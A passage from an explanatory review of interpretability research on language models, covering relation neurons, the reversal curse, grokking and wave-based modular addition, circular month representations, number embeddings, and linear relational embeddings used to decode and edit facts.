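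Liu and colleagues selected the neurons using English prompts only, but disabling them also reduced accuracy in nearly all cases when the questions were translated into German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese. This makes it less likely that a neuron was selected just because it responds to the words "The CEO of". The researchers separately identified neurons for subject types, such as companies. Some of these were also relation neurons, for example for companies and their CEOs, but most neurons belonged to only one of the two groups, which suggests that most relation neurons don't just detect the type of subject. These results are good evidence that some neurons respond to a relation across many subjects. They don't show that these neurons compute the answer, since disabling neurons that help the model recognise the question would reduce accuracy in the same way.

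### Facts that work in one direction

A person who learns that the Space Needle is Seattle's best-known landmark can also name the Space Needle when asked for Seattle's best-known landmark. Meng and colleagues found that each of their edits changed a fact in only one direction, and that changing it in both directions took two edits.

In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues showed that ordinary training has the same limitation. They invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies" and trained GPT-3 on many rewordings of each, always with the name and description in the same order. When the description came first in training, the model completed it with the right name about 97% of the time, but almost never gave the right description from the name. When the name came first in training, the model gave the correct name no higher probability after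 the description than a random name.

They also tested GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, on celebrities and their parents. It correctly answered 79% of questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" but only 33% of questions like "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?". The test on invented facts is cleaner because the researchers controlled the order in which the model saw them. Models can usually work out the reverse when the prompt itself contains "A is B", so the problem lies in recalling the statement from their weights, not in logic.

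The gradient explains why a model trained on "A is B" can fail to answer the reverse question. When the model reads "A is B" and predicts B, the update moves keys towards the hidden state that A produces and values towards the unembedding row of B. Answering the reverse question requires keys that match the hidden state produced by B and values that point to the unembedding row of A. If B never comes before A in the training text, the model never practices predicting A from B, so no update stores that key-value pair. The two directions also use different vectors for B, its unembedding row when B is the output and its embedding when B is the input.

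Zhu and colleagues reached the same conclusion mathematically in 2024 for two simple models, one of them a one-layer transformer. They proved that training can strengthen the weights from A to B without strengthening those from B to A. This suggests changing the training data, and in the same year Golovneva and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and in reverse, keeping names intact. The models did much better on reversed questions.

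## Circular embeddings and arithmetic on them, from 2022

A model has to memorise that Paris is the capital of France because no other fact implies it, but a network that has seen enough sums can work out the rest if its weights implement the rule for addition. Addition on a cycle, such as counting months past December, is the best-understood case of embeddings and weights learning a computation together. Researchers have worked out the whole algorithm in small networks trained only on such sums. Large language models also arrange months and weekdays in circles, but it is less clear how they use these circles.

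### Grokking

Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number, the modulus. Modulo 12, 11 + 5 is 4, because 16 − 12 = 4. The table of sums modulo 97 has 97 × 97 entries, so a researcher can train a network on some of them and test it on the rest. Each number is a separate token, and at the start nothing in the network indicates that 5 comes after 4.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained two-layer transformers on tables of this kind. In one run, they trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. It answered almost all the training questions correctly within 1,000 steps, but showed little sign of generalising to the other half until about step 100,000, and needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of those right. The researchers called this late improvement "grokking". The delay grew quickly as they reduced the training data. With weight decay,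 which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, the network needed less than half as much data as with most other changes they tried.

The researchers also plotted the rows of the output matrix in networks trained on modular addition. In some networks the numbers lay on a circle, which became visible when the researchers drew a line from each number to the one eight places further on. They did not establish how the network used the circle.

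Networks can learn arithmetic without the delay. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, text and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. They attribute grokking to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the weights.

### Addition with waves

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network computes. It was a transformer with a single layer, embeddings of 128 numbers and 512 MLP neurons, trained on 30% of the sums modulo 113. The input was "a b =", and the network had to give the answer c at the equals sign. According to their analysis, it does this in four steps:

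1. The embedding matrix represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the frequency, or how often the points go round the circle as a runs through all 113 values.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply the values for a and b and combine the products into the coordinates of the angle w(a + b).
3. The output weights compare this angle with the angle of every possible answer c, which gives the score cos(w(a + b − c)).
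4. The network repeats this for several frequencies and adds up the scores.

Step 2 uses the identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Step 3 uses the same kind of identity, but the values for c are fixed weights, so a matrix is enough. In step 2, a and b both vary, so the network has to multiply two variable quantities. Attention can do this because the attention weight on one number can depend on the other, and the layer multiplies that weight by a value. A nonlinear function of a sum also produces products, as (x + y)² contains 2xy. In the trained network, two of the four attention heads and most of the MLP neurons approximately computed second-degree combinations of this kind, usually at a single frequency.

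### Five months after November

The months of the year are a small enough example to work through by hand. If we number them from 1 to 12 and use one wave, with k = 1 and a modulus of 12, each month takes up 30 degrees of the circle.

| | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| November (11) | 330° | 0.866 | −0.5 |
| Five months | 150° | −0.866 | 0.5 |
| Their sum | 480°, or 120° | −0.5 | 0.866 |

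The last row follows from the first two by the identities. For example, its cosine is 0.866 × (−0.866) − (−0.5) × 0.5 = −0.5. Positions 16 and 4 have the same angle, so wrapping around takes no extra step. If the unembedding rows of the months lie on the same circle, each month's score is the dot product of its row with (−0.5, 0.866). April, at 120°, gets 1, March and May get 0.866, and October, on the opposite side, gets −1.

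April scores highest, by 0.134. With 113 positions the steps are much smaller, and the correct answer scores only 1 − cos(2π/113), or about 0.0015, higher than the next-best answer. A different frequency doesn't help, because 113 is prime and each frequency only puts the same 113 points in a different order. To make the correct answer ten times as probable as the next-best one, the network would have to multiply its scores by about 1,500, which takes large weights.

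Combining several frequencies separates the correct answer from the others, because an answer that is close to the correct one at one frequency is usually far from it at another. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5, and the highest-scoring of the other 112 answers, which is 16 places away, scores 2.59.

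### Removing the waves

Periodic weights alone would be weak evidence for this algorithm, so Nanda and colleagues also tested what the network's answers depend on. The network's test loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while deleting all the other components lowered it by 70%. If the network uses this algorithm, only ten directions in the MLP layer should matter, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss, and removing them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives every answer the same probability.

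The researchers also used the five waves to follow the algorithm during training. They measured the test loss when only those five frequencies were kept in the scores, and the training loss when those five were removed. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised answers, and its output did not depend on the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, but removing the five frequencies harmed the training answers more and more, so the network was already replacing memorised answers with computed ones. The test loss fell suddenly only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed most of what the network had memorised.

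The jump in grokking is therefore the end of a gradual process. These networks never generalised without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. The division run that Power and colleagues used to show the delay had no weight decay, but noise from its random training batches may have had a similar effect. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough training data, training and test loss fell together.

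*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one-layer transformers use between three and eight frequencies, and that other training settings can lead to qualitatively different mechanisms. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image generator that learned the wave algorithm for adding numbers shown as pictures, again using periodic features and the same identities.

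Multiplication seemed to be an exception, because earlier analyses found that networks used nearly all frequencies for it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that those analyses listed the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of a single, suitably chosen number. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their places in this list. The numbers 2 and 4 are second and fourth, and their product modulo 7 is 1, which is sixth. With the numbers in this order, only a few frequencies remain in the embeddings, and the network multiplies by adding on a circle.

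### Circles in language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for circles in models trained on ordinary text. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that point in similar directions and examined the part of the hidden state that each group describes. In GPT-2, the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay on a circle in order. Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023, had circles for weekdays and months.

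A model can represent weekdays and months as circles and still fail at arithmetic on them. Engels and colleagues gave three models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions and 29 of 49 weekday questions correctly, and Mistral answered 125 month questions and 31 weekday questions correctly. GPT-2 has both circles but answered only 10 month questions and 8 weekday questions correctly.

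In the two models that could do the task, the researchers edited the hidden state at the weekday or month in the prompt. They fitted a linear map from the hidden state to a circle, moved the point from Monday to Thursday, for example, and replaced everything else in the hidden state with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer nearly as much as replacing the whole hidden state with one from a prompt about Thursday. They also moved the point throughout the plane, and in Mistral the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

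This shows that the later layers read the starting day or month from the circle, but not that they find the answer by rotating it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B instead adds in ordinary base 10. To find the month six months after August, the model first adds 6 and 8, then converts 14 to February. It still uses waves for the sum, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, and it uses the same waves for other addition tasks. On this account, the model computes 16 as an intermediate step when finding the month five months after November. The algorithm from the small networks never distinguishes 16 from 4, so the two mechanisms are different, even though both start from months on a circle.

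It is also uncertain whether the positions between two days mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves the hidden state in Mistral towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moves it towards Tuesday, which suggests a continuous representation of time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times shifted the weekday's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. In sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the hidden state halfway to the next day barely changed the model's predicted hour. Moving it the same distance along a direction outside the circle that separates early from late times changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

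They also moved the hidden state around the circle at a constant speed in an early layer. The model's output changed little near each weekday and quickly in between, and the hidden states for weekdays in ordinary web text fell into seven clusters with nothing between them. These results suggest that the model represents weekdays as seven separate states that happen to lie in a ring. Time of day seems to have its own direction, almost at right angles to the plane of the ring.

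Sequences that do not repeat, such as years of history and number lines, form open curves with smaller ripples along them. In 2025, Gurnee and colleagues described such a curve in a model that uses it to determine when to insert a line break, a task that involves counting.

### Why months form a circle

Language models don't need arithmetic to learn these shapes. Karkada and colleagues, in their 2026 work on symmetry, found the same circles and curves in word vectors computed from Wikipedia counts. Their explanation uses M*, the matrix of co-occurrence relative to chance that word2vec approximates. They assume that the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, so January and March have the same value as June and August. This is called translation symmetry because moving both months by the same amount doesn't change the value.

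Four seasons are enough to show what follows. Suppose M* has these values:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Spring | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Summer | −0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Autumn | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |

Each row is the one above it, moved one place to the right. The pattern (1, 0, −1, 0), which contrasts winter with summer, is a mode. Its product with the winter row is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, with the summer row −1.5, and with the other two rows 0, so the matrix multiplies the whole pattern by 1.5, which is the mode's strength. The pattern (0, 1, 0, −1) is also a mode of strength 1.5, by the same calculation. These two patterns are a cosine and a sine that go through one cycle per year. The other two modes are weaker. The pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) has strength 0.3, and the constant pattern has strength 0.7, but the researchers remove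 the constant pattern by subtracting the average vector.

A word's coordinates are again its values in the unit-length modes, each multiplied by the square root of that mode's strength. In the two strongest modes, winter is at (0.87, 0), spring at (0, 0.87), summer at (−0.87, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.87), so the four seasons lie on a circle in calendar order. The weak third mode moves the seasons alternately up and down by 0.27.

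Proposition 1 in the paper extends this to any number of items, n, evenly spaced on a cycle. In simplified form, the coordinates of the item at position x are

√(2/n) · [√λ₁ cos(2πx/n), √λ₁ sin(2πx/n), √λ₂ cos(4πx/n), √λ₂ sin(4πx/n), …]

The strength λ_j is the sum of C(Δ)·cos(2πjΔ/n) over all intervals Δ, where C(Δ) is the entry of M* for two items Δ apart. The modes are Fourier waves, and their strengths are the Fourier transform of C. The proposition assumes that the vectors have enough dimensions for every mode.

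If co-occurrence falls off smoothly with the interval, slow waves are stronger than fast ones. Karkada and colleagues found that the counts for months and years fit an exponential decline well. If the counts fall by a factor of e over half a year, for instance, the twice-a-year wave would have about half the amplitude of the once-a-year wave. The slowest pair therefore dominates, and a plot of the two main directions shows a circle. The first step of the wave algorithm uses these same sines and cosines, which word counts alone can supply.

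Years do not repeat in a cycle, so the theory predicts that their vectors form an open curve, with the faster waves producing the ripples. It also explains why a linear probe can recover the year from the vectors, because a weighted sum of enough waves approximates a straight line.

The predictions match both word vectors for 25,000 words, trained on 2.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, and hidden states in Google's Gemma 2 2B. The theory correctly predicts the shapes and relative sizes of the waves, but usually not their absolute scale. Exceptions to the symmetry are visible in the results. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, which are the subject of many Wikipedia articles. "May" is out of place among the word vectors because it is also a verb, while in Gemma the context determines which meaning applies. U.S. states are unevenly spaced on the map, but the strongest modes still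 vary slowly from region to region in both kinds of model.

The embeddings of the months still form a circle without the co-occurrence counts for pairs of months, because words such as "ski" also vary with the season. To test how many such words are needed, the researchers set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to its chance value and cut the table down to the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words. The circle still appeared, but it did not when number words replaced the seasonal ones. As with deleted analogy pairs, the deletion changes too few entries, here 144, to disturb modes that many words share.

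This is good evidence of how the circle arises in word vectors. For language models, the argument is indirect and relies on the predicted shapes matching the observed ones.

### Structure from text and structure from a task

The circle in Nanda and colleagues' small networks must come from the task, because each number precedes every answer equally often. Word vectors are trained without such a task, so their circle of months must come from the text. Both the task and the text could contribute in a language model, and number tokens can be used to separate their effects.

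Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, examined the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, each of which is one token in Llama 3. They treated the embeddings as a signal that runs from 0 to 999 and measured its strength at each period. Every model they tested, including recent large language models, GloVe and non-transformer networks, had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. Even the counts of each number in the training text had these peaks, probably because people write round numbers more often than others.

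Embeddings can produce a peak without encoding the last digit in a usable way. Suppose each number's embedding is a single value, 5 times its last digit plus B times the rest of the number (so 347 gets 5·7 + B·34). If B is 0.03, all numbers that end in 3 lie between 15 and 18 and those that end in 4 between 20 and 23, so a linear probe can separate them. If B is 50, the numbers lie in their usual order, each last digit recurs along the whole line, and the probe does little better than chance. The peaks from the last digit are equally strong in both cases. Fu and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that a peak is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to succeed.

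They also found this difference in trained networks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a probe for the last digit scored 85 on a transformer with about 300 million parameters. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, had larger peaks, but the probe scored near 0 on it. This is a reason for caution about studies that rely on peaks alone. It matters less for the modulo-113 network, where deleting the waves destroyed the network's accuracy.

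To find out which part of the text makes the last digit readable, the researchers trained the same transformer on altered versions of 10 billion tokens of text:

| Training text | Probe score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers can influence each other | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| No number can influence another | 45.0 |
| Context of two tokens | 40.6 |
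| Numbers replaced with a sequence from other texts | 28.8 |
| Numbers drawn at random by frequency | chance |

The peaks were almost the same in all seven cases, so the frequencies of the numbers are enough to produce them. A readable last digit also depends on the words around a number, the other numbers nearby, and a long enough context, none of which fully accounts for it alone.

During training on unaltered text, the peaks and probe scores grew smoothly, without the jump seen in grokking. That fits the earlier finding that the gap between training and test loss disappears with enough data. Training used each piece of text only once, so the model had much less opportunity to memorise answers first and replace them later.

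Fu and colleagues then trained transformers from scratch on addition alone. When the numbers had up to nine digits, which the tokenizer splits into groups of three, probes recovered the remainder after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When sums only went up to 999, so that each number was one token, the probes stayed near chance, the embeddings depended on the training algorithm and the random starting weights, and one run never generalised. The researchers attribute the difference to carrying. In a long sum, each group of three digits in the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, so the network has to solve a modular problem. A sum that fits in one token never wraps around, so the network can solve it in other ways.

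The periods a task produces also depend on how the numbers are written. Training on addition in base 15 produced readable remainders on division by 3, 5 and 15, but training in base 16 produced none. The researchers point out that 10 is 2 × 5 and 15 is 3 × 5, so addition in those bases splits into two smaller cycles that a network can learn separately, while 16 is a power of 2 and doesn't split this way.

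## Relations as linear maps, from 2023

Paccanaro and Hinton (2000, 2001) designed their method to represent relations as matrices. A transformer isn't designed this way, and it applies many layers of attention and nonlinear functions between the subject and the answer. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) tested whether next-token training still leads the model to represent relations in a nearly linear way.

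The analysis starts from s, the enriched hidden state at the subject's last token, such as "Davis" in "Miles Davis". If the rest of the prompt is always "plays the", the remaining layers compute a function F that maps s to o, the final hidden state from which the model predicts "trumpet". F is nonlinear, but it might be nearly linear over the vectors that musicians produce. If so, one matrix and one added vector would approximate F for all of them.

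### Building the map

Hernandez and colleagues took the matrix from the network's own derivatives instead of fitting it to pairs of subjects and objects. The Jacobian of F at a subject s₀ is a matrix W that holds the rate at which each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate. For subjects near s₀,

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + b, with b = F(s₀) − Ws₀

The researchers averaged W and b over eight example subjects to find a map that works for the whole relation. In GPT-J, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so W has 16.8 million entries. Eight subjects are enough because each subject's Jacobian gives a value for every entry.

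The averaged matrix underestimates how much the output changes from one subject to another. Between two countries in the capital-city relation, for example, the real change was about four times as large as W predicted. The researchers link this to the transformer's rescaling steps, which discard the length of a vector. They corrected it by multiplying W by a constant β, which gives the linear relational embedding:

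LRE(s) = βWs + b

The maps for GPT-J used β = 2.25 for every relation. With β = 0, a map ignores the subject and always gives the same answer, which matched the model's own answer 17% of the time on average. The average match rate rose to 43% with β = 1 and 59% with β = 2.25.

### Faithfulness and editing

The tests covered 47 relations with about 11,000 pairs. More than half of the relations were factual, and the rest concerned common sense, word forms and meanings, and stereotypes such as the gender a model associates with an occupation. The researchers kept only the pairs that the model completed correctly when given an ordinary prompt.

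The first test, faithfulness, is how often the map's top token for a new subject is the same as the full model's. The second is a causal intervention. To change Miles Davis's instrument to the guitar, the researchers took the final hidden state o′ from a prompt about the guitarist Cat Stevens and ran the map backwards to find the change in the subject's vector:

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

The researchers added Δs to the hidden state for Miles Davis, ran the rest of the model, and counted the edit as a success if "guitar" became the most likely next token.

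An exact inverse works badly because it magnifies errors in directions that W shrinks almost to zero. If W shrinks vectors in some direction to 0.01 of their length, the inverse turns an error of 0.1 in the output into a change of 10 in the subject's vector. The researchers therefore used a low-rank inverse, which keeps only the directions that W transmits most strongly. They kept between 17 and 243 of the 4,096 directions, depending on the relation.

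| Relation in GPT-J | Different objects | Faithfulness | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative of an adjective | 57 | 98% | 94% |
| Past tense of a verb | 76 | 95% | 97% |
| Capital of a country | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Opposite of an adjective | 95 | 69% | 86% |
| Country a food comes from | 26 | 51% | 97% |
| Person's occupation | 31 | 49% | 66% |
| Company's headquarters | 163 | 21% | 49% |
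| Person's father | 968 | 7% | 28% |
| Company's CEO | 287 | 6% | 31% |

For 48% of the relations, the researchers found a linear map that reproduced the model's answers for most subjects. For company CEOs, none of the linear methods they tried reproduced more than 6% of the answers, although GPT-J could name the CEOs of dozens of companies. Most of the relations with the poorest results had names of people or companies as answers. The researchers suggest that there may be too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly in a single layer.

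The edits succeeded 81% of the time on average. In the relations the researchers plotted by layer, the edits worked about as well as replacing the whole hidden state with the other subject's. The researchers also tried inserting the final hidden state o′, or the unembedding row for "guitar", at the subject's position. This gave different results, so the edits don't work just by inserting the answer at that position.

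Editing succeeded more often than prediction for almost every relation. This is probably because the model's later layers still run after an edit and can make up for an imprecise change, while the faithfulness test relies on the map alone. The 31% for CEOs is therefore weak evidence of a linear relation. High scores on both tests, as for capitals, are much stronger evidence.

Faithfulness also depends on the layer. For an athlete's sport, it was high from layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J and then fell steeply. The fall disappeared when the prompt contained no relation words, so that "basketball" came straight after "LeBron James". This fits the researchers' suggestion that the later layers at the subject's last token switch from representing the subject to predicting the next word, which in the ordinary prompt is "plays".

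The maps can also reveal facts that the model doesn't output. Hernandez and colleagues wrote prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then began the sentence again. GPT-J completed it correctly only 2% of the time, but applying the relation's map to the subject's vector at its last mention gave the correct answer 54% of the time. The vector often still held the correct information, although the context had led the model to repeat the false answer.

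### A matrix where addition fails

The researchers compared their map with four simpler alternatives. All four were less faithful in every category of relation, and each comparison rules out a different explanation.

| Alternative | Explanation that its lower score rules out |
|---|---|
| Apply the unembedding directly to s | The answer is already the most prominent token in the subject's vector |
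| Add the average of o − s | The relation is one fixed step for all subjects |
| Fit a linear regression to eight examples | Any linear map estimated from eight pairs would do as well |
| Apply the method to the subject's token embedding | The subject's name is enough, without enrichment |

The failure of addition is easiest to see with small vectors. Suppose a relation takes three subjects to three objects as follows:

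| Subject | Object | Step from subject to object | Subject plus the average step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (−1, 2) | (1.67, 0.67) |
| (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, −1) | (0.67, 1.67) |
| (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | (1.67, 1.67) |

The three steps differ, so no single vector can take every subject to its object. The average step, (0.67, 0.67), has the smallest squared error. Adding it to the first subject gives a point closest to the second subject's object, and adding it to the second gives a point closest to the first's object. Only the third subject ends up closest to its own object.

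One matrix gets all three right:

W = [0 2; 2 0]

The semicolon separates the matrix's rows. The matrix swaps the two coordinates and doubles them, so (1, 0) becomes (0, 2), (0, 1) becomes (2, 0) and (1, 1) becomes (2, 2). Its inverse also gives the exact edit. To change the first subject's object from (0, 2) to (2, 0), the output must change by (2, −2). The inverse swaps the coordinates and halves them, so Δs = (−1, 1). Adding this to (1, 0) gives (0, 1), the second subject.

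### Relations carried out by addition

Addition can still carry out part of a relation at a later stage. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) examined the hidden state at the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer. They applied the unembedding to this state after each layer to see which token ranked highest.

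When researchers asked GPT-2 Medium for the capital of Poland, the top token was first "Poland" and then, at layer 19, "Warsaw". The output of that layer's MLP caused the switch. If this output encoded only the fact about Warsaw, adding it to a hidden state for another country should not produce that country's capital. The researchers tested this with unrelated prompts such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", which the model would normally continue with "China". When they replaced the outputs of MLP layers 18 to 23 with the layer 19 output from the Poland prompt, "Beijing" became the top token.

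They did the same with a vector for capitalising a word and one for forming the past tense, each taken from a single prompt. Across all test words, the intended answer ranked first in 53.5% of cases for capitalisation, 21.3% for world capitals and 7.8% for the past tense. These rates are low, but the vectors also moved many of the other intended answers up the ranking. The average rank of the correct capital city rose from about 10th to about 3rd. Subtracting the capitalisation vector produced lower-case words.

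The method worked only for one-to-one relations, not those where several subjects can share an object, as countries can share an official language. In GPT-J, it worked as well for capitalisation as it did in GPT-2 Medium, but its effects on capital cities and the past tense were weaker. The researchers chose the layers by hand for GPT-2 Medium, which could partly explain the difference.

These results are consistent with Hernandez and colleagues' finding that addition failed, because the two studies started from different vectors. Hernandez and colleagues tried to reach the final hidden state by adding a vector to the enriched hidden state at the subject. Merullo and colleagues added theirs after attention and earlier layers had already made "Poland" the top-ranked word at the last position. The remaining step is from one output word to another, much like the arithmetic with word vectors.

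The MLP layers seem to make this step mainly when the answer isn't in the prompt. In one test, the model had to name an object's colour. If the worked example used a capital letter, as in "Silver", the model had to turn "brown" into "Brown". If the example was in lower case, the model could copy the word from the prompt. Removing 24 MLP layers from BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, lowered accuracy by 73%, to 1%, when the model had to capitalise the word, but by only 17% when it could copy it.

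### How the maps relate to one another

At GPT-J's size, the 47 matrices, one for each relation, have about 788 million entries in total. To save space, Christ and colleagues replaced them with a tensor network, which builds every matrix from a shared set of smaller arrays. Each relation has its own vector, taken from the language model. The tensor network shortens the relation, subject and object vectors to fewer coordinates, then combines them through a three-way table. Each entry of the table links one coordinate from each of the three shortened vectors.

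If the shortened vectors have 8 numbers for the relation and 50 each for the subject and object, the shared arrays contain 4,096 × (8 + 50 + 50) + 8 × 50 × 50 = 462,368 numbers, less than a thousandth of the original total. In the experiments, tensor networks with under a million parameters gave more correct answers than the separate matrices.

The two methods use different information, so comparing them does not purely measure compression. Christ and colleagues trained the tensor networks on the correct objects, while the Jacobian method only approximates what the language model already does. The researchers also counted an answer as faithful if it matched the true object, rather than the model's own answer. The tensor networks did less well on subjects held out from training. Across a larger set of 79 relations, they answered an average of 42% of test questions correctly, compared with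 30% for always giving the relation's most common object. They beat this baseline in 49 relations and tied with it in eight.

The relations can share so much because many of the matrices extract the same property, as cross-testing showed. Matrices for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personality trait worked on each other's subjects about 65% of the time. The overlap can also have little to do with meaning. The matrix for a word's first letter did well on superlatives, probably because "tallest" often begins with the same token as "tall". Another group of interchangeable matrices, which includes those for the makers of computer chips and the mathematicians theorems are named after, seems to do little more than copy part of the subject. Cross-tests in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B gave similar groups.

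If relations formed a regular space, the tensor network should be able to produce the matrix for a relation it had never seen, using only the relation's vector. With ordinary relations, this worked only if the training set contained a relation so similar that the two matrices were already interchangeable. But when the network was trained on arithmetic relations such as "number plus 6" and "number times 9", its matrices for unseen arithmetic relations gave the right answer 96% of the time.

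Replacing the relation vectors with random ones destroyed this ability to generalise, so the network relied on the meaning in those vectors. Arithmetic also has many closely spaced relations, such as "plus 5", "plus 6" and "plus 7", while "mother of" has no comparable neighbours.

### Why some relations are linear

A relation might be linear because of the link itself or because of what the subject's vector already contains. Rohweder and colleagues tested the second explanation on OLMo-3-7B in October 2026. As in GPT-J, the maps were more faithful for some relations than others. In OLMo-3-7B, faithfulness was 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for people's fathers.

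To predict these differences, they used the readout they had developed with the neutral prompt "X is known for", which they call the entity lens. For a subject with hidden state s, it computes

mean over i of J_i(s − s_i)

where the s_i are the hidden states of other subjects of the same type and the J_i are their Jacobians under the neutral prompt. For Russia, with Spain and Italy for comparison, this brings out associations such as "vodka" and "Kremlin" rather than "Europe". The unembedding then turns the result into a ranking of all tokens. The researchers looked up where the model's answer to each actual question came in this ranking, and took the median over all subjects of a relation. The lens itself uses no relation prompt and no objects.

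| Relation in OLMo-3-7B | Median rank of the answer | Faithfulness of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Country a city is in | about 3 | 89% |
| Capital of a country | about 7 | 87.5% |
| Person's native language | about 50 | 92% |
| Person's occupation | about 550 | 71% |
| Person's father | about 5,100 | 7.5% |
| Person's university | about 24,000 | 59% |
| Company's CEO | about 32,000 | 5% |

Across 28 relations, higher ranks were associated with higher faithfulness, with a rank correlation of 0.74. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when the researchers left out one type of subject at a time, such as people or countries. Accounting for how common the answer tokens were and how many subjects shared each object raised the correlation slightly. Word counts from the training text also predicted faithfulness, but less well.

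So a relation is probably linear largely because its answers are prominent in the subjects' vectors. Results from other models support this general idea more strongly than they support the lens as a measure of it. In the seven models that Rohweder and colleagues tested, the lens's correlation with faithfulness ranged from 0.43 in GPT-J to 0.74 in OLMo. In Qwen3 8B, applying the unembedding directly to the subject's hidden state predicted faithfulness better than the lens did (0.79 compared with 0.66). The lens was also sensitive to prompt formatting, and its correlation in Qwen3 8B was only 0.34 without a line break before its neutral prompt.

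The number of possible answers explains many of the exceptions. The rank of the answer was a poor guide for relations with few possible answers, because a map can find the right one by elimination. There are only a few continents, for example, and the map for a landmark's continent reached 92% although the median rank was about 270. Nearly everyone has a different father, however, and the map for a person's father failed more badly than the rank suggested.

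The scoring also inflates some results because both studies compared only the first token of each answer. OLMo answered "University" for 54 of 91 people, so the map could be marked correct without identifying the institution. An early version of the test gave two relations about presidents perfect faithfulness scores because the model and the map both predicted a space before the year. Fixing this lowered the scores to 74% and 79%. Without the fix, the overall correlation would have been 0.42 instead of 0.74.

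They also chose the layer and β for each relation using the same subjects they used to report faithfulness, so the maps may do less well on new subjects. The 87.5% for capitals comes from fewer than ten test questions.

Within a single relation, the lens poorly predicted which facts the map would get right. The median correlation between the two rankings was only 0.24, partly because the model confused people with similar names. For the actor Barry Sobel, the lens returned "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel better.

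If the subject's vector already contains the answer, the relation's map only has to select it. Rohweder and colleagues tested this by exchanging parts of two maps, one for capitals and one for largest cities. They used 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and for which the model answered both relations correctly. The full capital map gave the correct capital for 12 countries, and its constant vector b alone gave none. Combining this vector with the subject term βWs from the largest-city map also gave 12 correct capitals. For these two relations, the constant vector seems to determine whether the map produces the capital or the largest city, while the matrices are nearly interchangeable. The reverse exchange, which combined the largest-city vector with the capital map's subject term, reduced the number of correct largest cities from 12 to 8.

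Addition therefore plays a larger role than its poor score as a complete map suggests. A matrix can bring out the information about cities in the subject's vector, and adding a constant vector for the relation can then favour one city. However, the experiment covered only two pairs of related relations. Father and mother would have been a harder test, but the researchers could not include them because the maps for those relations almost never gave the right name.

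### Linearity in models with the same predictions

Two language models can give the same probabilities for every text and still have different vectors. For example, rotating all the final hidden states and unembedding rows together leaves every dot product between them unchanged. A linear relation might therefore be an accident of how one network arranges its vectors. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) prove that, under certain conditions, a relation is linear either in all models with the same predictions or in none of them.

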